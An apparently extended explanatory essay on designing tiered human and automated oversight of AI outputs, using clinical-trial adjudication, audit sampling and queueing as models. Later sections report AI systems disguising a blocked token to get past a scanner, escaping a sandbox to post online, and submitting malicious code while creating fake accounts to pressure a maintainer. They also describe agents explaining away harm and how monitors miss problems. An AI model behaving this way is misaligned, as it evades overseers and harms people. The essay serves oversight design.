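If experts read only the outputs that the first tier escalates, comparing the two tiers' verdicts will make the first tier seem to miss nothing. In the 10,000-output example, the first tier escalated 1,070 outputs, 80 of them harmful, and closed 8,930, 20 of them harmful. It had flagged every harmful output the experts read, so its false-negative rate appears to be zero but is 20%. It had also flagged every harmless output they read, so its false-positive rate appears to be 100% but is 10%. The comparison gives the correct value only for precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful.

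Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains how it arises. Before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, for example, a scan may show hot spots where the cancer could have spread, and doctors can biopsy each one. If the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to biopsy, so they can't check whether the scan missed something.

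Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for the cases that experts did not see. In one study that de Groot and colleagues reanalysed, doctors tested whether patients could straighten an injured elbow. They planned X-rays for those who couldn't and follow-up phone calls for those who could. But 181 patients who passed the test had an X-ray anyway. Based on these X-rays, the share of passing patients without a fracture was below the 97% needed to rule out fractures safely. If doctors chose to X-ray the worst-looking elbows, this estimate is too low.

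User complaints are a similarly weak check on AI outputs. An overseer who counts an output as harmless because nobody complained will make the first tier look better than it is.

### Weighting the checked cases

The remedy is to have experts check an audit sample, drawn at random from the cases the first tier closed. The overseer then has to correct for experts reading every escalated output but only a few of the closed ones. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that assumes unchecked cases resemble checked cases with the same first-tier verdict. In practice, the overseer weights each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

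Suppose experts audit one in ten of the closed outputs, find the two harmful ones we would expect, and make no errors.

| | Escalated | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an expert reads it | 100% | 10% |
| Outputs read | 1,070 | 893 |
| Harmful outputs found | 80 | 2 |
| Weight | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated harmful outputs | 80 | 20 |

Without the weights, the first tier seems to have missed 2 of 82 harmful outputs, or 2.4%. With them, it missed 20 of 100.

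De Groot and colleagues note that this correction works only if the decision to check a case depended on nothing but the first verdict. Researchers can't test that assumption using the cases they have. An overseer who draws the audit sample at random doesn't need to test it, because they know the chance of selection.

### How many to audit

When harm is rare, a small audit reveals little. If experts read 300 of the 8,930 closed outputs, they have about an even chance of finding none of the 20 harmful ones. If they find none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harmful rate is still about 1%, or 89 outputs. At that limit, the first tier would have missed 89 of 169 harmful outputs, so its false-negative rate could be anywhere from zero to 53%.

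Finding one harmful output isn't much more informative than finding none. Each audited output represents about 30, so the estimated number of harmful outputs is zero if the audit finds none, about 30 if it finds one, and about 60 if it finds two.

| Outputs audited | Expert hours | Harmful outputs found, on average | Chance of finding none | Typical error in the estimate of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
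| 300 | 25 | 0.7 | 50% | ±24 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 2.2 | 9% | ±13 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 6.7 | under 0.1% | ±6 |

The typical error here is one standard error, so the estimate will be off by more than this about a third of the time. The overseer would need to audit about 1,240 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. An overseer can also combine small audits from several weeks if the AI system, its users and the first tier haven't changed much.

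These figures assume that the experts are always right. With the 5% error rates used earlier, the experts would wrongly call about 15 of the 300 audited outputs harmful and would probably find at most one that really was. After weighting, the estimated number of harmful outputs missed by the first tier would be about 465.

The overseer should therefore have two more experts read every output that the first expert calls harmful, and count an output as harmful only if all three agree. This takes at most about 31 extra readings. If the experts' errors are independent, it removes nearly all the false alarms and keeps about 86% of the harmful outputs.

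### Auditing the riskier groups more heavily

An overseer can get more from 300 readings by auditing some groups more heavily than others. Suppose the first tier was somewhat doubtful about 930 of the outputs it closed, and these contain 15 of the 20 harmful ones, while the other 8,000 contain five.

| Audit of 300 | Chance of finding none | Typical error in the estimate of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
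| All closed outputs at random | 50% | ±24 |
| 110 doubtful, 190 others | 13% | ±18 |
| 200 doubtful, 100 others | 2% | ±21 |
| 300 doubtful, no others | 0.3% | no estimate for the others |

The best split depends on what the audit is for. An overseer who mainly wants examples of missed harm, perhaps to retrain the first tier, should read mostly doubtful outputs. For estimating how much harm the first tier missed, a split of 110 and 190 is close to the best, and about as precise as a random audit of 530 outputs. Reading only 100 of the other outputs makes the estimate less stable, because each one then represents 80 outputs.

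The weights matter even more when the groups have different chances of selection. If experts read 200 doubtful outputs and 100 others, they would find about 3.3 harmful outputs on average, or 1.1%. Applying that rate to all 8,930 outputs would give an estimate of 98 missed harmful outputs, nearly five times the true number.

### Treating LLM ratings as cheap measurements

A first tier's ratings can also make an audit more precise. Kim, in a paper from May 2026, proposes having an LLM judge rate every output and people rate a random sample. Evaluators usually compare the two sets of ratings once, decide that the judge is good enough, and discard the human ones. Kim instead uses the human ratings to correct the judge's average:

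estimated average = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the sample

If the judge's average is 4.0 out of 5 and people rate the sampled outputs 0.3 lower on average than the judge does, the estimate is 3.7. Because the sampling chances are known, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The number of human ratings needed depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Let N be the number of outputs the judge rates, and n* the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. Rearranged, Kim's formula is:

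human ratings needed = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and an investigator without a judge would need 200 human ratings (n*). If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. If people can provide 100 ratings, the judge needs to rate only 400 outputs. The number of human ratings can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), or 60, however many outputs the judge rates.

R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and an overestimate can make the results less precise than planned. If the true value in this example were 0.50, the 65 human ratings combined with the judge would be only as precise as 126 human ratings without it.

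People can also rate more outputs of the kinds that the judge predicts badly. With two groups of 500 outputs and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the smallest sample that matches 200 human ratings has 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101, so the reduction is modest. Kim finds a reduction of up to 12.9% when the judge is very good on one group and very poor on the other, and barely 2% when the gap is moderate.

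The method is much better suited to quality scores than to rare harm. Most of the first tier's flags in the 10,000-output example are false alarms, so the flags explain only about 5% of the variation in whether an output is harmful. At that R², an overseer who needed 200 human ratings without the judge would still need at least 190 with it. Dividing the outputs by risk and reading more of the risky ones, as in the audit above, helps more.

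### Searching the RECORD trial again

Trial organisers have also gone back to look for what the first tier missed. RECORD compared the diabetes drug rosiglitazone with older drugs in 4,447 patients. The trial was open-label, and reviewers at a 2010 FDA advisory meeting worried that its low event rate meant sites had overlooked or mishandled events. The FDA required the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, to commission a new review, and the company hired DCRI to conduct it.

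Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues describe the search in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. A computer program scanned the trial's database for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, and coordinators separately read the paper records. The program flagged 2,520 possible heart attacks and strokes, many of them duplicates, and the coordinators added 77. To audit the search itself, a physician then rescreened a random 5% of the participants in whom the coordinators had found nothing, but the article's quality-control findings don't include a count of what this rescreening found.

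The search found few new events. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that the new committee added 11 heart attacks and 11 strokes and removed three heart attacks and seven strokes. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 0.95 (95% CI 0.78 to 1.17), compared with 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) originally.

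Reclassifying the deaths changed the totals more than finding new events did. The number of deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes rose from 131 to 184, mainly because the new committee more often called a poorly documented death "unknown", and the trial counted unknown deaths as cardiovascular. The two committees agreed on the cause of only 199 of the 251 deaths that both reviewed.

The result is reassuring about the events in the trial's records, but this search, like the one in GLASSY, couldn't find events that the sites had never written down. It was also hard to collect more evidence by then, because some research groups had disbanded and some countries' rules prevented access to records. When DCRI asked sites for more information about 70 suspected heart attacks and strokes, it received new data for 19, and only two verdicts changed. An AI overseer can avoid much of this difficulty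 by storing closed outputs with their context, so that an expert can still judge them months later.

### Auditing tumour readings

Cancer researchers developed audits mainly because reviewing every scan was expensive. Central reviewers often reread all the scans in a trial to check when each patient's cancer had grown. This can cost $4 million to $5 million in a large trial, according to *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015).

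The rereading often changed individual verdicts without changing the trial's conclusion. DuBois, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Improved Insights into Effects of Cancer Therapies*, reported that local and central reviewers disagreed about when the cancer had grown in 36% to 53% of patients, yet they saw no substantial difference in the estimated treatment effects. But the estimates did differ substantially in one of the trials they list. For the colorectal cancer drug panitumumab, the hazard ratio was 0.39 from local reviewers and 0.54 from central ones, though the drug looked clearly effective on either reading. Patients in the comparison group could switch to the drug once their own doctor said that the cancer had grown, which may have encouraged doctors to say so early.

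Central review isn't a perfect reference either. Once the local doctor decides that a cancer has grown, the patient usually leaves the treatment plan and has no more trial scans. A central reviewer who disagrees can't see when the cancer later grows, so that patient's data in the central analysis have to end at the last scan. These patients were probably closer to getting worse than those who stayed, and losing them can bias the central result.

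Stone and colleagues compare two audit methods and propose a third. Lori Dodd's group estimates the hazard ratio that a full central review would give by combining local readings of all patients with central readings of a sample. Like Kim's design, this method supplements a cheap measurement of everyone with an expensive measurement of a few. If the combined estimate doesn't confirm that the drug works, central reviewers read the remaining scans. The audit needs to be larger when the drug's benefit is smaller. *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoint* (Amit, Bushnell and colleagues, 2009) reports a test on a breast cancer trial with a large benefit, in which auditing 20% of patients would have confirmed the benefit 88% of the time.

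Ohad Amit's group instead checks whether disagreements between local doctors and central reviewers favour one treatment. Suppose local doctors report that the cancer has grown in 100 audited patients in each treatment group. If central reviewers think the doctors reported growth too early for 20 patients in each group, the errors probably haven't favoured either treatment. If they think so for 30 patients on the old drug and 10 on the new one, the doctors may have made the new drug look better than it is. The method also compares how often doctors reported growth too late in each group.

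In the third method, the overseer divides the central hazard ratio by the local one and orders a full review unless the sample makes a large gap unlikely. Stone and colleagues use a ratio of 1.25 as an example of an unacceptable gap. In a trial of 500 patients, the audit has a 90% chance of triggering a full review if the gap is that large. If there is no gap, the chance of avoiding a full review depends on the size of the audit:

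| Patients audited | Chance of avoiding a full review |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 47% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 96% |

The audit samples separately from patients whose local doctor said their cancer had grown and patients whose local doctor said it had not, so it also checks the negative verdicts. The paper estimates that auditing half of a trial's patients would save $1 million to $1.25 million. Three of its four authors worked for AstraZeneca, which has an interest in cheaper reviews, but the FDA's outside advisers also supported sampling in 2012. According to Pink Sheet's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events*, the advisers wanted the agency to remain free to require full reviews in some trials.

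An overseer could use Amit's comparison to check whether a first tier favours one of two AI models. But passing wouldn't show that the first tier rarely misses harm, because it could miss half of each model's harmful outputs and still pass.

Central review changed little in INTEGRATE, a trial of the drug regorafenib for advanced cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. The trial was double-blind, but side effects such as a rash could have revealed who was taking the drug. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports that central reviewers disagreed with the sites about 8 of 147 participants. The hazard ratio was 0.39 using the sites' verdicts and 0.40 using the central ones.

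For most participants, though, the central reviewers read reports of the scans, not the scans themselves, so they would have repeated any mistake in a report. Independent radiologists read the scans of only 20 participants. They eventually agreed with the sites on 18, but the first radiologist had initially disagreed on six of those.

Sjoquist and colleagues also simulated how much biased error would matter. When they moved the date of growth four weeks later for 10% of patients on the drug and four weeks earlier for 10% of those on placebo, a true hazard ratio of 0.60 became 0.54. A bias of that size couldn't explain INTEGRATE's result, but it could make a weaker drug look worthwhile.

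The sample of scans came mainly from the first participant at each of 18 sites, and the organisers told the sites at the start whose scans they would need. This was another weakness, because a doctor who knows whose scans the radiologists will check may take more care with that patient. An overseer of AI outputs should therefore draw the audit sample only after the first tier has given its verdicts.

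## Running a tiered review of AI outputs

Trial organisers write their committee's rules into a charter before the first case arrives. An overseer of AI outputs needs a charter too, but it has to cover more because an AI review may have to stop something that is still happening, whereas a trial committee judges events that are already over.

### A charter for AI review

Suppose a chain of clinics uses an AI agent that answers patients' messages, books appointments and requests repeat prescriptions. Its charter could contain these rules:

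| | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Categories | Harmful, harmless, or impossible to tell from the record. Experts decide separately whether the agent did something nobody had authorised. |
| Evidence | The whole conversation, the clinic's instructions to the agent, the patient's current medicines and a log of the agent's actions. Experts see the first tier's verdict only after giving their own. |
| Triggers | A dose above the published maximum, any mention of suicide, any change to a prescription. |
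| Stopping | The first tier or any member of staff can stop the agent. Only the duty doctor can let it continue. |
| Time limits | 30 minutes for urgent cases and one working day for others. If the time runs out, the action doesn't go ahead and a nurse contacts the patient. |
| Appeal | A patient or clinic can ask for a second expert, who doesn't see the first expert's verdict. |
| Records | Each expert's verdict and reasons, the evidence they saw, and the time of every step. |

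The category for unclear cases stops experts from calling an output harmless just because part of the file is missing. A flag from the first tier is only a suspicion, so it shouldn't be a category. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, makes the same distinction. Its monitor looks for agents that misread the user's instructions when doing something consequential, such as deleting data. A flag means someone needs to review what the agent did, but it doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed.

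Experts need to see all of an agent's actions in sequence, because each step can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI has since added a monitor that reviews the entire run.

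But a full record can be too long for anyone to read. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A person would need around 50 hours to read a million tokens. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the material, and its investigators still had doubts about how reliable the AI's answers were. Experts who work from an AI-written summary should be able to open the original passage behind each statement.

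Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it, because a wrong stop usually only causes a delay. In OpenAI's internal system, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows what they asked for but also wants the job finished, so someone else should decide the serious cases, much as the SENATOR trial kept a site's investigator out of the full committee's decisions on that site's cases.

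Appeals can correct some wrong stops. OpenAI's developer guide describes no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so a user with a legitimate task may have to start again. Appeals are much less useful for catching missed harm, because people rarely appeal an answer they were happy to receive.

The paperwork should also be the same whether an expert agrees with the AI or overrules it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. If the doctor overrules the tool, they have to document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and they may be liable if the tool was right. Accepting the tool's answer is easier for the doctor but may put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. A charter can require a short written reason for either verdict,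 though it can't remove the liability.

An overseer who relies on another company's monitor should keep separate records. OpenAI's alerts to developers may not include a reason, and OpenAI warns that they aren't a complete audit history. It tells developers to keep the agent's tool calls and the identifiers of the requests involved. OpenAI also publishes some cases from its own research and internal use. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

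### How long a case waits

A time limit is realistic only if the experts have time to spare. The simplest estimate comes from queueing theory. Suppose one expert reviews cases in the order they arrive, the cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others (strictly, review times follow an exponential distribution). The load is the share of the expert's time that the cases take up:

load = cases per hour × hours per review

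The average time a case waits before the expert opens it is then:

mean wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

For a 15-minute review, this gives:

| Load | Cases per hour | Mean wait | Cases waiting, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 15 minutes | 0.5 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1 hour | 3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.25 hours | 8 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 4.75 hours | 18 |
| 99% | 3.96 | 24.75 hours | 98 |

Going from 80% to 95% takes only 0.6 more cases an hour, but makes the wait almost five times as long. At 100% the queue grows without limit. An overseer who lowers the escalation threshold slightly to catch more harm can therefore cause long delays for every case, including the urgent ones.

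An expert at 80% load has one hour in five free. That time need not be wasted, because the expert can read audit cases and put them aside when an escalated case arrives.

Very uneven review times make the wait longer. Suppose 95% of cases take five minutes and the other 5% take nearly three and a half hours, perhaps because they involve long agent transcripts. The average review still takes 15 minutes, but the mean wait at 80% load rises from one hour to about 4.7 hours. Sending the long cases to a separate expert would keep the short ones from waiting behind them.

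Cases wait much less when experts share a queue. If five experts each have their own queue and are busy 80% of the time, cases wait an hour on average. If they share a single queue, the wait falls to about eight minutes, because a case waits only when all five are busy. But a chemist can't take a cardiologist's cases, so a review that needs many specialities will have some queues with few experts and long waits.

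The overseer can also put urgent cases first. If a tenth of the cases are urgent and the load is 95%, urgent cases wait about 16 minutes on average and the rest about 5.25 hours. Without priorities, the average wait for all cases would be 4.75 hours.

These formulas assume that an expert is always on duty. In March 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had analysed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts that needed human review. At 15 minutes each, those alerts would take 250 hours, less than a third of one full-time reviewer's working hours over that period. But someone who works 40 hours a week is away about three-quarters of the time, and an agent can keep running all weekend. An overseer with few alerts may therefore still need several people on a rota.

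### What happens in the meantime

While a case waits for review, the overseer can hold the action, let it go ahead, or take a step that can be reversed. Suppose the clinics' agent is about to delete a batch of patient files it has classed as duplicates. There is a 0.5% chance that they aren't duplicates, losing them would cost £10,000, and each hour of delay costs £20. Archiving the files instead would cost £5 and avoid 90% of the loss if the agent is wrong. The review takes 15 minutes after the wait, and we assume the expert reaches the right verdict.

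| | Expected cost at 80% load | Expected cost at 95% load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the deletion until the expert decides | £25 | £100 |
| Delete the files now and review later | £50 | £50 |
| Archive the files now and review later | £10 | £10 |

When the expert has some spare time, holding the deletion does half as much harm as letting it go ahead, but when the expert is overloaded, holding it does twice as much. An overseer who sees only the harm from delays may respond to a long queue by letting more actions through, even though adding an expert or archiving the files would be better.

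Some steps, such as publishing information, look reversible but aren't, because deleting the original does little once the information is public. OpenAI's July 2026 account of long-running models describes a test in which a model had instructions to post its results only on the workplace chat service Slack. The public benchmark it was working on called for results on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

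Answers are hard to take back too. If a patient asks the clinics' agent whether two medicines are safe together, an hour's wait for an expert to review the answer may be acceptable. If the patient has already taken both and feels faint, the agent should immediately tell them to call an ambulance, before an expert reviews the rest of the answer.

OpenAI's monitor for developers lets actions proceed and reviews them afterwards. Its guide warns that an action may be finished before the monitor finds a problem, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. An alert can also show a pause as successful when the agent hasn't stopped. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. Protection also depends on how a developer connects to the model. Some connections allow an automatic stop, some produce only an alert, and one older kind isn't covered by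 this monitor.

The first tier or a person on duty should be able to stop a dangerous action immediately and leave the verdict to the expert. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported on an agent that reached the internet from a training environment. OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping its research models, which, according to its *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But if that decision has to wait for an expert at 80% load, the hour in the queue adds far more delay than the 35 seconds.

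Control Room also stops model output if the system itself fails. The clinics' charter applies the same principle to prescriptions, so an action doesn't go ahead just because nobody reviewed it in time. For low-risk tasks such as confirming an appointment, the overseer might let unreviewed actions go ahead by default, because delaying thousands of confirmations could cause more harm than a few mistakes.

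### What existing systems do

The internal monitoring in OpenAI's October 2026 account has the same broad structure as the tiers described here. It has four automated layers before any human response: initial probes, a model that reviews the behaviour, an AI agent that investigates further, and a final automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. The audits are important because a simulated attack can only test for problems that someone thought to simulate.

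Automated review costs money even if no expert reads anything. In August, after OpenAI had paused some of its training, Constantin (2026) reported that the company's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. The overseer pays this cost for every output or action the first tier checks, whereas the cost of experts depends on how many cases that tier escalates.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents an experimental system for medical questions, modelled on how nurses, doctors and specialists share work in hospitals. Language models play these roles in three tiers. Each model outputs a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate the case. A single model can start an escalation, but the next tier can refuse it and send the case back with comments.

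The system did better than the other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and using stronger models in the lower tiers improved the results. Both findings fit the fact that later tiers can't correct an error that never reaches them. But allowing escalations to be refused creates another point where a real problem can be missed. An overseer who allows refusals should include some of the refused cases in the audit.

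In a smaller study, clinicians' feedback raised the system's accuracy at medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care) from 40% to 60%. This was a large gain, but the system was still wrong in two out of five cases.

The system often triggered human review even when its models were confident, particularly when they rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible if a mistake would have very serious consequences. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's January 2026 meeting listed both triage by uncertainty and "risk-tiered escalation", which depends on what is at stake.

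An overseer needs to know both how likely an output is to be wrong and how much an error would cost. Suppose one output has a 20% chance of being wrong and an error would cost £1,000, while another has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error would cost £100,000. An overseer who considered only uncertainty would send the first output to an expert, but its expected loss is £200, compared with £1,000 for the second. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI safety research body, likewise notes that the potential harm rises with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

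Participants at the Duke meeting also thought light checks were enough for low-stakes AI, such as tools that draft documents or route work, and blamed excessive validation of these tools for delays. For AI that informs how a trial runs or how researchers analyse it, they recommended focused checks of the elements most critical to quality. They also suggested supervisory AI agents that would monitor another model for changes in performance and escalate cases when performance crosses a set threshold. But they warned that these agents could make a system more complex and fragile, and would themselves need research. The meeting's report gives no test results and lists practical frameworks for escalation as still to be developed.

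### When someone else is also checking

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a second human check for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves the date to 2 December 2027.

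Two people are safer than one only if both keep checking carefully. Suppose one person working alone confirms 5% of false matches. Two equally careful people with independent errors would both confirm only 0.25%. But if each relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and confirms 25%, together they will let 6.25% through, more than one careful person would.

People are less likely to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They couldn't meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers compared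 a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

The team's software usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams ran the finished software on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

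Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes. The table shows the estimated improvement over the ordinary team across the five models they tested. The last column shows how much of that improvement they could explain by agents testing the software, finding the harm and trying to fix it.

| | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
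| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The group chat's improvement could have been due to chance. The written specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them check more, which may be why it worked best when combined with a safety lead.

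Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another and having the manager review everyone, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also tried telling every programmer they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, and requiring programmers to report any concerns to the manager. None of these closed the gap. Requiring agents to report concerns can't do much if they seldom look for problems.

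This is indirect evidence about reviewers, because most of the agents were building software and only some were assigned to check it. All were Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams also did worse on safety, by 3 to 17 percentage points, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

Still, an overseer can guard against this problem with little effort. The charter can make one expert responsible for each case, including for checking whether the record is complete. If a second expert will read some cases, the first shouldn't know which ones. The overseer can then compare their separate verdicts. The overseer can also measure whether experts miss more known problems when they expect a second reading.

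### Expert verdicts as training labels

An expert's verdict can also improve the first tier. Each verdict, paired with the output it concerns, is a labelled example, and developers can train a new version of the reviewer on thousands of these. They can also use similar judgements to train the AI system itself. In a common method, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The AI system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

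Training data will be skewed if its labels come only from escalated cases. In the 10,000-output example, about 7.5% of escalated outputs were harmful, compared with 1% of all outputs, so a reviewer trained only on the escalated ones would tend to overestimate how common harm is.

The missing examples are a bigger problem. Suppose the first tier recognises dangerous advice about medicines only when the answer names the drug, and closes every answer that refers to "the white pills". No expert sees those answers, so training on the experts' verdicts can't teach the next version to recognise them. That version will close them too, and so will the one after it.

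Treating every closed output as harmless would make the estimated overall rate of harm more accurate, but would make this worse. The 20 harmful outputs that the first tier missed would enter the training data labeled as harmless. The new reviewer would then learn to miss them, and its misses would appear correct.

Adding labels from an audit sample, weighted as they would be to estimate missed harm, corrects the proportions. But an audit of one in ten closed outputs will contain only about two of the 20 harmful ones that were missed, which is too few to teach a model much. They are more useful for finding others like them. If one mentions "the white pills", the overseer can search the closed outputs for similar phrases and ask experts to label the results.

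The overseer should also keep some randomly chosen labels out of the training data. A reviewer may do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones, so the developer needs separate cases to test it and set its confidence threshold.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose which comparisons people should label when an AI can label the rest. The method trains a model to predict how much human labels on particular examples would improve a reward model. The resulting mixture of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on questions that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This differs from sending people the hardest or most dangerous cases, because a training label is valuable for what the model can learn from it, whereas an expert's review is valuable for the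 harm it could prevent.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label every comparison first. They then used a reward model's scores to find labels that were probably wrong, and asked people to correct those. On two datasets, this matched the results of having people label everything, with 6% to 7% of the human work. The method depends on the reward model's scores revealing the language model's mistakes. If both models make the same mistakes, those labels will look correct and no person will check them.

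## Where AI oversight differs from a clinical trial

Trial committees work under conditions that suit them. Anyone who recommends the same design for AI outputs assumes that those conditions carry over. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Overseers can define the category before they see the cases.
2. The file contains the evidence that a verdict needs.
3. The verdict can wait until the experts have finished.
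4. The thing they judge doesn't change because someone is judging it.
5. The experts are right more often than the first tier.

If all five conditions hold, escalating doubtful cases and treating the experts' verdicts as final should work about as well for AI outputs as it does for heart attacks. Trials meet these conditions only roughly, and AI oversight meets them less well. But different trial methods depend on different conditions, so an overseer who can't meet one can still use many of the methods.

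### "Stroke" and "deceptive"

When two neurologists disagree about whether a patient had a stroke, a better scan would often settle it. But if the reviewers of an AI's answer mean different things by "deceptive", more evidence won't settle whether the answer was deceptive.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested AI agents that handle requests from bank customers. Two LLM judges and a person labelled the agents' messages. Agreement between the person and each judge, measured by kappa, was 0.81 and 0.92 on whether a message denied something the agent had done, and 0.75 and 0.90 on whether it claimed too much. Kappa was at most 0.09 on whether a message was misleading about the status of a request, and the researchers declined to interpret those labels.

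Kappa can be low because a category is rare, but at least one of the disputes was about what counts as misleading. When a security check flags a transfer, the bank's manual requires the agent to tell the customer that the transfer is "under standard processing". The judges often called this misleading, and it may be, but the agent was following the bank's instructions. Agreement was still poor when the researchers excluded these cases.

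*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared ways of scoring agents on a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring matched human verdicts about whether the agent had done the task correctly in about 82% of cases, but matched verdicts about whether it had followed policy in only 65%. The human annotators also found policy hard to judge. People agree much more when they have clear pass-or-fail criteria. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare paperwork, two reviewers gave the same answer on 56 of 60 items (a kappa of about 0.87).

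A defender of the trial model can reply that medicine had the same problem and dealt with it by writing definitions. "Deceptive" can likewise be broken into narrower questions, such as whether the agent said something false, whether its own log recorded the truth, and whether the user acted on the false statement. The banking study supports this approach, since agreement was high on the narrow questions.

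A charter works less well for defining "harmful", because nobody can list every harm in advance. A new product may cause a kind of harm that the charter doesn't mention, and experts who follow it strictly will record that output as harmless. Experts need a way to report a serious problem that fits none of the categories.

Written criteria and separate votes are still useful for each narrow question. But the overseer no longer has a definition that stays fixed from the first case to the last, and so can't directly compare one month's figures with another's. Suppose experts find 40 deceptive answers in a sample of 1,000 in January, widen the definition in March, and find 60 in a new sample of 1,000 in June. If they reread the January sample under the wider definition and find 55, the change in definition accounts for 15 of the 20 extra answers, and chance could easily account for the other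 five.

### Evidence that the model wrote itself

Hospital files have gaps, and in PARAGON-HF those gaps led a committee to reject many admissions that were probably real. But the troponin report in a patient's file comes from a laboratory, whereas much of the file on an AI agent is text that the agent itself produced, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills and had deliberately given them internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world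 harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning might have recorded the attack as an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the reasoning mentions a simulation.

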